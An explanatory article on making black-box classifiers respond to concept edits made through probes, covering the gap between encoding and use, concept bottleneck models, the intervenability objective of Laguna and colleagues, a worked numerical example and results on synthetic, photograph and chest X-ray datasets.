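# Fine-tuning neural networks so that edits made through concept probes change their predictions

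## Why a network can encode a concept without using it

A concept probe is a small model that predicts a *concept*, a human-understandable attribute of an input, from the internal activity of a neural network. Examples are "has stripes" for a photograph of an animal and "pleural effusion present" (fluid around the lungs) for a chest X-ray. The network is a *black-box network*, meaning that it learned only from inputs and target labels and has no layer reserved for concepts. Researchers first built probes to find out what information such networks hold. In a smaller body of work, they also use probes to correct predictions. They change the network's internal activity until the probe's output changes, and they train the network so that these edits change its predictions.

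Edits made through concept probes often have no effect on a network's predictions unless the network has been fine-tuned to respond to them. Suppose a classifier gives a patient's chest X-ray a 0.12 probability of being abnormal. A probe attached to the classifier detects no pleural effusion, but the doctor can see one on the film, so she corrects the probe's output. Software adjusts the classifier's internal activity until the probe detects an effusion, then runs the rest of the classifier again, and the probability is still 0.12. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, devised a procedure for making such corrections and found that chest X-ray classifiers did not respond to it until they were trained further.

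### Reading an activation and editing it

A network can be split at one of its layers into an *encoder*, h, which is the part up to that layer, and a *head*, g, which is the part after it. For an input x, such as an X-ray, the encoder produces a list of numbers, the *activation* z = h(x), and the head turns z into a prediction. The whole network is f(x) = g(h(x)). The head has no access to x, so information about the X-ray can affect the prediction only through z.

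Laguna and colleagues start from a modest set of images with concept labels. They run the images through the encoder and train a probe q to predict the labels from the activations, keeping the network's weights fixed. When a user corrects a concept value for an image with activation z, an algorithm looks for a new activation z′ that is close to z and for which q(z′) gives the corrected value. Replacing z with z′ is a *concept edit*. The head g then computes the new prediction, g(z′).

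A concept edit changes a value inside the model for one input. It doesn't change the network for the next patient, or anything outside the model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a swollen knee. Swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it, but correcting a model's value for swelling can still make its arthritis grade more accurate. Whether a doctor's correction changes the prediction depends on whether the head's output varies with the part of z that the probe reads, and has little to do with whether swelling causes arthritis.

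An activation of two numbers, z = (z₁, z₂), can show how a network encodes a concept without using it. Suppose z₂ is about 0.8 in patients with an effusion and about 0.2 in patients without one. A probe that reports an effusion whenever z₂ exceeds 0.5 will be right nearly every time. Suppose also that the network's head computes σ(10(z₁ − 0.5)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a patient with z = (0.3, 0.2), the head returns σ(−2), or 0.12. To make the probe report an effusion, the edit raises z₂ to 0.8. It leaves z₁ alone because changing z₁ would move the activation further from its original value without affecting the probe. The head uses only z₁, so it still returns 0.12.

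The same holds for activations of any length. If the probe is linear with weights w, the shortest edit that changes its output has the form z′ = z + αw, for some number α. If the head is also linear, with weights v, its score changes by α(v·w). The probe's accuracy depends on how well the direction w separates patients with the concept from patients without it, and not on v, so v·w can be zero even for an excellent probe. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the general proposition that a readout can recover a variable from a representation even when setting that variable to any value leaves the classifier's output distribution unchanged.

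A trained network can encode a concept almost perfectly while making almost no use of it. *The Objective Decides* (2026) describes a network that predicts the next state of a physical system. A linear probe on the network's activations accounts for nearly all the variation in the system's energy (R² ≈ 1). Yet moving the activations along the energy direction changes the next-state prediction no more than moving them along a matched random direction.

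### Three ways to get an edit that does nothing

There are at least three ways z₂ could have come to encode the effusion while the head depended on z₁, and they call for different remedies.

The target may not depend on effusions. In that case, z₂ holds information the task doesn't need, and the prediction should stay the same after the edit. An unchanged prediction is a fault only when the new concept value gives a reason for a different one.

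Or the encoder may have stored the effusion twice, once in each number, with the probe using one copy and the head using the other. The network does use the concept in this case, but the edit changed the wrong copy. A better probe might fix this without any change to the network.

In the last history, z₂ tracked chest drains, the tubes that clinicians insert to remove effusions, rather than the effusions themselves. Drains and effusions occur together often enough for the probe to score well, but an edit through this probe changes the network's representation of the drain. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) warn in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a successful probe shows only that something correlated with the property is present and cannot identify what it is.

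### Information the task never called for

Ravichander and colleagues also tested the first history directly, using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. They kept the 69,652 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in this subset, so it can't help a network tell the three answers apart. They trained four kinds of sentence encoder on the subset, then trained probes to recover tense from the encoders' sentence vectors, using other sentences in which tense did vary. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equally large samples of the full collection. They repeated the experiment for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

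The probes did about as well either way. For one encoder, the probe's accuracy on tense was 82.8% after training on the past-tense subset and 82.9% after training on ordinary data. Guessing would give 50%. Across the twelve pairings of encoder and property, the gap was always less than three percentage points. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random vectors instead, the same encoder's tense accuracy on the full collection fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But they also found incidental encoding in an artificial task without pretraining. A network that only had to compare the first letters of two strings still encoded whether a string contained a "c", although the letter occurred at random.

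The comparison is limited because nobody established that ordinary MultiNLI requires tense, so tense may have been of little use to both groups of encoders. The experiment also didn't change any activations to test the effect on the head's output. It does show that a probe can score around 80% on a property that was not useful for the network's training task.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) intervened on the activations of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They tested how its word predictions change when a grammatical property is removed from the activations. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left, repeating this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common class. Deleting directions does damage regardless of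 what they encode, so the researchers also deleted an equal number of random directions as a control. With intact activations, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Commonest-class guess | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2% | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
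| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity type | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe finds the start of a phrase in BERT's representations more accurately than it finds grammatical relations. Yet removing information about phrase starts doesn't hurt BERT's predictions, while removing grammatical relations ruins them. Across the six properties tested, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the predictions was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation reliably, so the two results for phrase boundaries are more persuasive evidence. Those two results come from runs in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When that word was hidden, as in BERT's original training, removing phrase boundaries lowered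 accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, which is small but more than in the random control.

The large drops in the upper rows are more doubtful. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the experiment on three of the six properties and found that the removal method destroyed much more than its target. For grammatical relations, it made 779 deletions in a space of 768 dimensions, and the same number of random deletions did even more harm. Two more precise methods, which delete about one direction per class, left word accuracy at 79.5% and 86.8%, while their random controls stayed near 94%. The head therefore does depend on grammatical relations, but the loss is 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the original experiment. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had no data for phrase boundaries. The original finding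 there is arguably stronger, because the original method tends to remove too much, yet it removed phrase boundaries without hurting the predictions.

Elazar and colleagues' explanation for the phrase boundaries is that BERT may use them in an earlier layer, so that the last layer still encodes them without using them. Editing the same concept could then change predictions at one layer but not at another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, observed this in an image network that they had trained to count objects. They copied parts of the activation from a run on one image into a run on another (an interchange intervention) and checked whether the predicted count changed accordingly. In the final layers, probes read the total count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches did not change the prediction. In the middle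 layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, yet copying them flipped the prediction. This was one network on simple synthetic images, but the result suggests that probe accuracy is a bad way to choose which layer to edit.

### The same information stored twice

Redundancy is harder to detect because it can produce the same result as irrelevance, with the prediction staying the same after the concept is edited. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* They first measured how much the activations of three BERT-based models reveal about a word's depth in the grammatical tree of its sentence. In the original BERT, the full activation of 768 numbers carried an estimated 2.7 nats of information (a nat is about 1.4 bits). The first half alone carried 2.2 and the second half 2.6. Each half held most of the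 information in the whole, so a probe could score well while leaving many of the informative numbers unused.

The remedy was the *dropout probe*, which is trained with a different random subset of its inputs blanked out in each batch. A probe that relies on a single copy of the information repeatedly loses it, so training pushes the probe to use every copy. An edit made through the probe changes all the copies, including whichever one the head uses.

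The researchers tried this on ambiguous sentences. One prompt for a question-answering model was "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" They edited the activations towards one grammatical reading or the other and checked whether the answer changed to match. Edits through ordinary probes had small or erratic effects, and an earlier study with such probes had concluded that the question-answering model did not use syntax. Edits through dropout probes clearly shifted the model's answers in the expected direction, and editing towards the correct reading improved its answers on a difficult test set. Dropout made the probes more useful for editing here, even though it made them worse at predicting syntax by the usual measures.

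Tucker and colleagues also tested two models trained for natural language inference, and no edit through any probe shifted more than 1% of the predicted probability. These models may not use syntax, but a null result like this can always be the result of a faulty probe. The question-answering model would also have seemed not to use syntax before dropout probes were tried on it.

### Building the concepts in

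Designing the network around its concepts from the start avoids all this. A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) predicts the concepts first and computes its output from those predictions alone. Koh and colleagues showed how to turn an ordinary network into a CBM by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty whenever a unit differs from its concept label. To edit a concept, the user overwrites its unit, without having to search for a nearby activation.

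In Koh and colleagues' experiments, bottleneck models lost little or no accuracy compared with standard networks. On 36,369 knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, the best bottleneck models graded arthritis with an error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of images and the standard network 17.5%. Correcting just two concepts on the knee X-rays reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when Koh and colleagues put too little weight on the concept labels during training, setting the concepts to their true values made the grades slightly worse.

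A concept bottleneck needs concept labels for every training image, and some labels take scarce expertise. According to *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), a lay person can recognise a fracture, one of the thirteen findings labelled in the public X-ray dataset CheXpert, but recognising an enlarged heart takes a nurse or physician, and some findings require a radiologist. A probe needs labels for far fewer images. The bottleneck also changes the architecture, so a hospital that already has a working classifier would have to train a new one.

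A bottleneck also loses useful information unless its concepts capture everything in the input that bears on the target. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) writes this condition as I(Y; C) ≈ I(Y; X), where X is the input, C the concepts, Y the target, and I mutual information, or how much one variable reveals about another. Thirteen findings will rarely satisfy it for the full range of chest problems. A side channel can carry the missing information around the bottleneck, but Koh and colleagues point out that it may also carry the edited concept. That would recreate the redundancy problem, because the user would correct one copy while the output still depended on another.

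### How to judge a repair

Fine-tuning a black-box network for concept edits aims to make it as editable as a concept bottleneck model without the drawbacks of one. Success depends on three quantities, and improving one may worsen another.

*Ordinary accuracy* is the network's performance on its task when nobody edits anything. Four measures of it recur:

- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
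- AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve) summarises how many of the cases that a model flags are truly positive as it flags more and more of the positives. Guessing gives the share of positives in the data, so a low value can be respectable for a rare finding.
- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, and lower is better. Some authors sum it over all classes, which doubles the figure for a yes-or-no target.
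- Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the X-rays to which a well-calibrated model gives a 70% chance of being abnormal, about 70% are.

*Edit reliability* is how consistently a concept edit changes the prediction in the way the new concept value calls for. Researchers usually assess it with an intervention curve, which plots performance on test data as they set more and more concepts to their true values. The curve starts at the accuracy without edits, then rises if the corrections help on average and falls if they do harm. Because it is an average, the curve can rise even when many single edits push a patient's prediction the wrong way. This matters to the doctor because she makes her edits one patient at a time.

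*Probe faithfulness* is the degree to which a prediction depends on what the probe reads. Probe accuracy can't substitute for it, as the phrase boundaries in BERT show, and a good intervention curve doesn't guarantee it. Retraining the head of the two-number classifier so that the output follows z₂ lets the doctor's correction change the diagnosis. But if z₂ was tracking chest drains all along, her correction changes the diagnosis through the network's representation of chest drains, not through the concept the probe is named after.

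## Fine-tuning for intervenability: the objective and the algorithm

If a head ignores the information a probe reads, retraining the head on edited activations can make it depend on that information. Laguna and colleagues call their method *fine-tuning for intervenability*. They take images with both concept and target labels, edit each activation to match the true concept values, and adjust the head so that its predictions on the edited activations are closer to the target labels. When a doctor later corrects a concept on a new X-ray, the software makes the same kind of edit, and the prediction should now change.

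Laguna and colleagues have users correct concepts rather than overrule the classifier's prediction because the relationship between concepts and target is often nonlinear, and the user may not know what it is. A doctor can be sure that she sees an effusion and still be unsure how much it should change the probability of a diagnosis, given everything else on the film.

### Searching for the edited activation

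An edit starts from a full list of concept values, c′. It contains the user's corrections and, for every concept she left alone, the probe's own prediction. Ideally the edited activation would be the closest one to z at which the probe's output is exactly c′. That is often impossible, because a probe that outputs probabilities never quite reaches 0 or 1. Laguna and colleagues therefore solve a softer problem:

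z′ = the activation u that minimises λ · Lᶜ(q(u), c′) + d(z, u)

Here Lᶜ is the concept loss, which measures how far the probe's output is from c′. For yes-or-no concepts, it is cross-entropy, which for a known answer is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to that answer. In the main experiments, d is the straight-line distance between the two activations. For concepts the user left alone, the concept loss is lowest when the probe's output doesn't change, so the formula also keeps those concepts roughly the same.

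λ sets the balance between matching c′ and staying close to z. If λ is small, the probe's output may fall well short of c′, the corrected value. Raising λ brings the output closer to c′, but the edited activation may end up somewhere the encoder never puts a real input. Laguna and colleagues plotted original and edited activations for their synthetic data, using the two directions in which the activations vary most. At λ = 0.2 the edited activations mostly stayed among the originals, and at λ = 0.4 many of them lay outside. The main experiments used λ = 0.8, which the researchers didn't tune and describe as an "average case" in a range from 0.2 to 3.2. Larger values made edits to untuned networks more effective.

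Edits to untuned networks worked less well on synthetic data and animal photographs with cosine distance, which compares the directions of two activations and ignores their lengths. Laguna and colleagues suspect that the right distance depends on how a given network arranges its activations.

The formula for a concept edit includes neither the head nor the target label. *Conceptual counterfactual explanations*, a related technique, use both: they start from a different target label and search for concept changes that would make the network predict it. Because this search uses the head, it finds changes that the head responds to, whereas the head may not respond to a concept edit.

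When the head does respond, one edit can correct several concepts at once. In an example from Laguna and colleagues, a network classifies a photograph of a grizzly bear as an otter. The probe's outputs for "fierce", "muscle" and "walks" are all below 0.1, and its output for "timid" is 0.91. The user reverses all four, and the prediction changes to grizzly bear.

### The intervenability measure

Laguna and colleagues define *intervenability* as the expected loss on the target before an edit minus the expected loss after it:

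intervenability = E[ Lʸ(g(z), y) − Lʸ(g(z′), y) ]

Lʸ is the target loss, such as the cross-entropy between the predicted diagnosis and the true one, y. The average E is over inputs with their true concepts and labels, and over edited concept values c′ drawn from a distribution π. Intervenability is positive if edits reduce the target loss on average, zero if they leave it unchanged, and negative if they increase it. The same definition applies to concept bottleneck models, with g(c′) as the prediction after the edit.

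The distribution π specifies which concepts to edit and what values to give them. Laguna and colleagues used two versions:

- *Random subset*: pick a fixed number of concepts at random, set them to their true values and keep the probe's predictions for the rest. Koh and colleagues evaluated concept bottleneck models in this way.
- *Uncertainty-based*: favour the concepts whose predicted probabilities are closest to 0.5. The weight of each concept is about 1 divided by its distance from 0.5, so a concept at 0.55 is nine times as likely to be the first choice as a concept at 0.95.

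In practice a doctor would choose which concepts to edit, in place of π, and she might choose them neither at random nor by the probe's uncertainty. An intervenability score therefore depends on the probe, λ, the distance and π as well as the network. If π leaves every concept at its predicted value, the search returns the original activation and the score is zero for any network. If π replaces a concept with random noise, the predictions of a network that uses the concept will usually get worse, so its score will be negative. Intervenability is then close to *model reliance*, an older measure of how important a variable is to a model. Model reliance divides the loss with noise by the loss without it, whereas intervenability subtracts the loss with noise from the loss without it.

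Intervenability can assess only some edits, because the label y stays the same when the concepts change. Setting a concept to its true value should bring the prediction closer to y. But a user can also make a hypothetical edit, for example to ask what the network would predict if this patient had no effusion. In another of Laguna and colleagues' illustrations, a user edits the concepts for a correctly classified photograph of a grizzly bear until the network predicts a polar bear. The edit does what the user wanted but raises the loss, because the photograph still shows a grizzly. With true concept values in π, intervenability therefore measures only how well corrections work.

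A low intervenability score isn't always a defect, even when the concepts are relevant to the target. Laguna and colleagues point out that true concept values add little when the activations already encode the concepts almost perfectly. Cross-entropy also can't be negative, so intervenability can't exceed the loss before the edit, and a network whose loss is already low can't score high. Suppose one network's loss falls from 0.60 to 0.30 after edits and another's falls from 0.35 to 0.25. The first scores 0.30 and the second 0.10, although the second has the lower loss both before and after the edits.

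### From the measure to a training loss

Intervenability is differentiable, so gradient descent can maximise it directly. Training can widen the gap between the losses before and after edits by lowering the loss after edits, which is the aim, or by raising the loss before them. A network could therefore have high intervenability but make terrible predictions before edits. Laguna and colleagues warn that maximising intervenability alone may reduce predictive performance, and they combine it with the ordinary target loss.

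Write A for the ordinary loss, Lʸ(g(z), y), and B for the loss after the edit, Lʸ(g(z′), y). Intervenability is the average of A − B. Since training minimises a loss, and intervenability should go up, it enters with a minus sign and a weight β:

A − β(A − B) = (1 − β)A + βB

The result is a weighted average of the two losses. Training is nearly ordinary when β is close to 0, and predictions before and after edits count equally when β = 0.5. Laguna and colleagues restrict β to values above 0 and up to 1. If β were larger than 1, the weight on A would be negative, and training would again lower the total by making the unedited predictions worse.

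At β = 1 the weight on A is zero, and only B remains. Adding the ordinary loss then cancels the incentive to make unedited predictions worse but leaves no incentive to keep them good, so they can improve or deteriorate as a by-product of training on edited activations. Laguna and colleagues used β = 1 in all their experiments. Performance without edits mostly held up, though it fell visibly on photographs of birds.

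### Why the experiments used β = 1

Laguna and colleagues give the reason most clearly in the first version of the paper, from January 2024, where they write that they chose β = 1 to avoid a three-level optimisation. In the general version, training changes the encoder as well as the head. This changes every activation, so a probe fitted to the old activations may no longer fit. The outermost problem would be to find good weights for the encoder and the head. Evaluating candidate weights would require searching for each image's edited activation, and that search would require a probe newly trained for the candidate encoder. Each gradient step on the encoder would have to account for how it changes both the probe and the edits.

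Laguna and colleagues avoid this by training only the head and leaving the encoder unchanged. The activations then stay the same, so a single probe needs to be trained only once and is as accurate after fine-tuning as before. They also mention that other models built on the same encoder keep working. A hospital might use one encoder for several diagnostic tasks, and changing it for one of them could disrupt the rest.

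Both advantages come from freezing the encoder, however, and neither requires β = 1. Developers could freeze the encoder, set β to 0.5, and train the head equally on edited and unedited activations. They would still have only one probe to train, and the extra computation would be small because the encoder already has to produce the unedited activations for editing. Even at β = 1, the loss depends on the encoder, since each edit starts from an activation that the encoder produced. Laguna and colleagues name end-to-end training of the network and probe as future work, but a frozen encoder with a smaller β would be a much simpler experiment. It would show whether keeping some weight on the ordinary loss protects unedited predictions, and how much it reduces the reliability of edits.

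### The algorithm step by step

The paper's Algorithm B.1 covers the β = 1 case. It needs a trained network, a set of inputs with concept and target labels, a choice of π, d and λ, and learning rates for the edits and for the head. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Train the probe q to predict the concept labels from the encoder's activations.
2. Shuffle the annotated inputs and divide them into small batches.
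3. For each batch, compute the activations z, the head's predictions g(z) and the probe's predictions q(z).
4. Draw edited concept values c′ from π.
5. Start with z′ equal to z and move z′ by gradient descent to lower λ · Lᶜ(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′). Stop when a step changes the activations by less than a set amount, or after a maximum number of steps.
6. Run the head on z′ and compute the target loss against the true labels.
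7. Take one gradient step on the head's weights to lower that loss.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 for every batch, and repeat from step 2 for every epoch, meaning one full pass through the annotated data.

The algorithm uses gradient descent in step 5 to change the activations while all weights stay fixed, and in step 7 to change the head's weights while the activations stay fixed. The unedited predictions g(z) from step 3 don't enter the loss, and they matter only if π uses them to choose which concepts to edit.

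Laguna and colleagues used these settings in their main experiments:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Probe | Linear, trained for 150 epochs |
| Edits during fine-tuning | A random half of the concepts set to their true values |
| λ | 0.8 |
| Distance | Euclidean |
| Fine-tuning | 150 epochs, in batches of 64 |
| Exception | ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs: 20 epochs for both the probe and the fine-tuning |

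The researchers trained both the probe and the head on *validation data*, which they had kept out of the network's original training. For MIMIC-CXR, one of the two collections of chest X-rays, this was a tenth of 54,276 images, or about 5,400. The algorithm makes one edit per image in each of 150 epochs, or roughly 810,000 edits in total. The method still takes little computing time because a graphics processor can edit a whole batch within seconds. With a pretrained encoder, fine-tuning took between ten minutes and an hour on every dataset, whereas training an X-ray classifier from scratch took up to ten hours.

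Fine-tuning on validation data gives the head new labelled examples as well as edits, and new examples can improve a head even without edits. A fair test of the edits therefore has to compare the method with other kinds of fine-tuning on the same data, as Laguna and colleagues did.

### Supervised learning on edited activations

With a frozen encoder, fine-tuning for intervenability at β = 1 is ordinary supervised learning with edited activations as inputs. Although the paper's notation suggests a nested optimisation, the algorithm doesn't have to solve for z′ again each time the head changes. The edited activation depends on z, the probe, the concept values, λ and the distance. None of these depends on the head's weights, unless π uses the head's predictions to choose its edits, which the random-subset version doesn't. A developer could compute all the edited activations in advance, save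 them with their labels, and train the head on the saved file.

Choosing the concepts at random gives the head many versions of each example. The X-ray datasets have thirteen concepts, and there are 1,716 ways to choose six of them and the same number to choose seven, so the head rarely receives the same edited activation twice. Training on altered copies of the data is a common way to make networks more robust. Here the alterations also supply the true values of half the concepts, which the original activation may lack.

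Supervised learning on these inputs can make the head respond to edits because editing makes the activation's component along the probe's direction a less noisy indicator of whether the patient has an effusion. If effusions help to predict the diagnosis, gradient descent will give that component more weight. In the synthetic experiments, the head was a single linear layer with a logistic output, so fine-tuning it meant refitting a logistic regression with 257 parameters. Training on edited activations can move the head's weights v until v·w is no longer zero, where w is the probe's direction.

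If effusions don't help to predict the diagnosis, the objective doesn't push the head to depend on them. This is a strength of the objective, because it only forces a response to edits that make the predictions more accurate.

The weakness of the β = 1 loss is that it trains the head only on edited activations, but the head often has to work with unedited ones, which it receives whenever nobody makes a correction. The probe may also predict concepts more accurately on the annotated images than on new ones, because those images help train it. How much the mismatch matters depends on how far the edits move the activations, and λ = 0.8 is twice the value at which Laguna and colleagues already saw edited activations leave the normal range in their synthetic data.

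### A worked example

A two-number activation is enough to follow a full training step. Let the probe's output be the first number itself, and let the patient's activation be z = (0.2, 0.5). The patient does have an effusion, so the corrected value is 1. To get an exact formula for the edit, use squared error as the concept loss and squared distance in place of plain distance, and set λ = 4. The edited activation (u₁, u₂) then minimises

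4(u₁ − 1)² + (u₁ − 0.2)² + (u₂ − 0.5)²

The second number affects only the distance, so it stays at 0.5. Setting the derivative with respect to the first number to zero gives 8(u₁ − 1) + 2(u₁ − 0.2) = 0, so u₁ = 0.84 and z′ = (0.84, 0.5). In general, the edit covers λ/(λ + 1) of the gap between the probe's output and the corrected value, which is four fifths here. The formula applies only to squared error and squared distance, so this λ of 4 isn't comparable with the 0.8 in the experiments.

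Suppose the head has weights (0, 2) and a bias of −1.2. Its score for the unedited activation is 2 × 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.2, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.45. The head gives the first number no weight, so the edited activation gets the same score and the network still predicts 0.45. Its intervenability for this patient is therefore zero.

Suppose we now take one training step on the edited activation, with a true label of 1, cross-entropy as the target loss and a step size of 1. For a logistic head, the step adds the prediction error, 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, times the input to the weights, and adds the error itself to the bias. The new weights are about (0.46, 2.27) and the new bias about −0.65. The first number now has a nonzero weight, so the edit changes the prediction from 0.64 to 0.71.

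The unedited prediction also rose, from 0.45 to 0.64, which is much more than the 0.07 difference the edit now makes. Most of that rise came from the bias, which applies to every patient regardless of edits. The post-edit loss fell by 0.45, from 0.80 to 0.35, but intervenability rose by only about 0.10. The rest of the improvement would have occurred without any edit. A lower training loss is therefore poor evidence that edits have become more effective, and testing this requires comparing predictions with and without edits on new data.

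A second patient shows that unedited predictions can also get worse. Her activation is (0.8, 0.7), so the probe detects an effusion, but she doesn't have one, and her true label is 0. Correcting the concept to 0 changes her activation to (0.16, 0.7). One step of size 1 from the original head, on the sum of both patients' losses, changes the weights to about (0.37, 1.89). The two losses' effects on the bias cancel.

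| Patient | True label | Before the step, edited or not | After the step, unedited | After the step, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With effusion | 1 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Without effusion | 0 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Edits now help both patients, but for the patient without an effusion, the corrected prediction is hardly better than her original one, and the uncorrected prediction is worse. Her intervenability rose from 0 to about 0.14, and about 0.13 of that came from the increase in her unedited loss. The head now depends on a number that was nearly right in every training example but is wrong for her until a doctor corrects it.

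The probe was wrong about the concept for both of these patients. When it is right, a head that depends on the concept may make better predictions even without edits. The overall effect on the accuracy of unedited predictions depends on how often the probe is right and how much the concept contributes to the diagnosis.

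## What intervenability fine-tuning did on synthetic data, photographs and chest X-rays

Fine-tuning for intervenability should make a network respond to corrections without making its ordinary predictions worse. Laguna and colleagues tested it on one synthetic dataset, four collections of photographs and two of chest X-rays. They evaluated every model on separate test data and ran each experiment ten times from different random starting points. On all seven datasets, edits helped the fine-tuned network more than the untuned one. The method's value also depends on how it compares with simpler methods that use the same labels, and on how well it predicts when nobody makes an edit.

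### The rival models

Laguna and colleagues compared their method with five alternatives:

- *Untuned black box*: the original network with a probe attached. The user edits it by searching for a new activation, as with the fine-tuned network.
- *CBM*: a concept bottleneck model trained from scratch, with concept labels for the whole training set and equal weight on the concept loss and the target loss.
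- *Post hoc CBM*: the original encoder and probe with a new head, which receives the probe's concept predictions and nothing else. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou introduced the design in 2023. The user overwrites the predictions on their way to the head.
- *Multitask fine-tuning*: further training of the encoder, head and probe together, on the sum of the target loss and the concept loss. The user edits the activation through the probe.
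- *Appended concepts*: a frozen encoder and a head with one extra input per concept. An extra input holds the concept's value if it is known and 0.5 if it isn't. During training, each concept has a 50% chance of being hidden in this way. A correction replaces the 0.5 with a 0 or a 1.

Multitask fine-tuning should help if edits fail because the network encodes the concepts poorly, since it trains the encoder to make them easier to read. But nothing in its loss makes the head use the concepts. Appending the concepts gives the head the corrected values directly, but the head also still receives the old activation, which may carry the uncorrected value.

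None of the five retrains the head on unedited activations from the validation data, as setting β = 0 in the general loss would do. This omission is unfortunate because such a comparison would have been the most direct way to separate the effect of the edits from that of the extra examples.

Laguna and colleagues published the effects of edits only as curves, with no table of values. Their descriptions show which methods did better than others, but seldom by how much.

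### Synthetic data

To make the synthetic data, Laguna and colleagues passed 1,500 random input numbers through a randomly initialised network with 30 outputs, and set each concept to 1 if its output reached the median. They computed the target by passing the 30 concepts through a second random network and again thresholding at the median. They generated 50,000 points and used 10,000 of them for validation.

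In this version, the true concept values determine the target exactly. The untuned network reached an AUROC of only 0.686, which left plenty of room for improvement, and corrections helped somewhat even without fine-tuning. They helped the CBM much more, as one would expect when the data have the same structure as the model. After fine-tuning for intervenability, the black-box network's intervention curve was comparable to the CBM's. The post hoc CBM did slightly worse.

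The second version is closer to medical practice because the labelled concepts leave out most of the information relevant to the target. The first random network had 120 outputs, and the target depended on all of them, but only 30 were labelled. A CBM predicts from those 30 alone, whereas a black-box network's activations can also contain information about the other 90. The untuned black-box network outperformed the CBM, and fine-tuning for intervenability made edits more effective while preserving that advantage.

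In the second version, correcting the post hoc CBM's concepts made its predictions worse. Laguna and colleagues suspect *leakage*, where a predicted concept value carries information about something other than the concept. A head trained on the probe's predictions might learn, for example, that 0.6 and 0.7 for the same concept tend to go with different values of a hidden variable. Replacing either number with a 1 corrects the concept but removes that information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in ordinary CBMs, whose error could rise when users corrected several concepts, and also attributes it to leakage. Another possible cause is that the head learned from predicted probabilities, so a vector of exact zeros and ones may be unlike anything in its training data.

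Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed a hybrid version that adds a second, linear predictor from the activation directly to the output. When Laguna and colleagues tried it, it improved average performance slightly but did not improve the slope of the intervention curves. This isn't surprising, because the added predictor uses the uncorrected activation.

Corrections raised AUROC and AUPR less in networks with multitask fine-tuning or appended concepts than in the untuned network. The multitask result is more informative because that training deliberately improved the encoding of the concepts. A probe could read them more easily, but the head still didn't make better use of them, which is another example of the gap between encoding and use.

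Laguna and colleagues also shrank the validation set, using the version in which the concepts determine the target. Edits to the fine-tuned network became only moderately less effective, and still had a clear benefit at 0.5% of the original size, which is 50 labelled points. Edits became considerably less effective for the post hoc CBM and for a CBM trained only on the reduced set. The comparison with the second CBM is unequal, because the fine-tuned network had already learned the task from 30,000 points with target labels, while that CBM had to learn everything from as few as 50. The experiment does show that even very few concept labels are useful to a developer who already has a trained network.

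Prioritising edits to the concepts the probe was least sure of made no difference on the synthetic data, where every concept is about equally hard to predict and equally useful. On animal photographs, it made performance improve faster as more concepts were edited. A nonlinear probe made edits to untuned networks more effective on both datasets, so the main experiments, which used a linear probe, probably understate how effective such edits can be.

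### Photographs

*Animals with Attributes 2* (AwA2) consists of 37,322 photographs of 50 species, with 85 concepts such as "fierce" and "walks". Every photograph of a species has the same concept values, whatever the animal is doing in it. Correcting enough concepts therefore more or less identifies the species, and all the methods did well. Edits improved the untuned network, and the network fine-tuned for intervenability surpassed the CBM. The other two kinds of fine-tuning didn't bring this improvement. Replacing the image encoder with Inception, which has a different design, didn't change the outcome.

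On AwA2, edits made with cosine distance slightly lowered the untuned network's AUROC, but the fine-tuned network responded to them as well as it had to edits made with Euclidean distance. The head can apparently adapt to whichever kind of edit it trains on, which helps developers who don't know which distance suits their network.

The *Caltech-UCSD Birds* collection (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and its 112 concepts are also assigned by species. The CBM performed very well on CUB. Fine-tuning for intervenability made edits considerably more effective than in the untuned network, and more effective than in the post hoc CBM, but it lowered accuracy when no edits were made.

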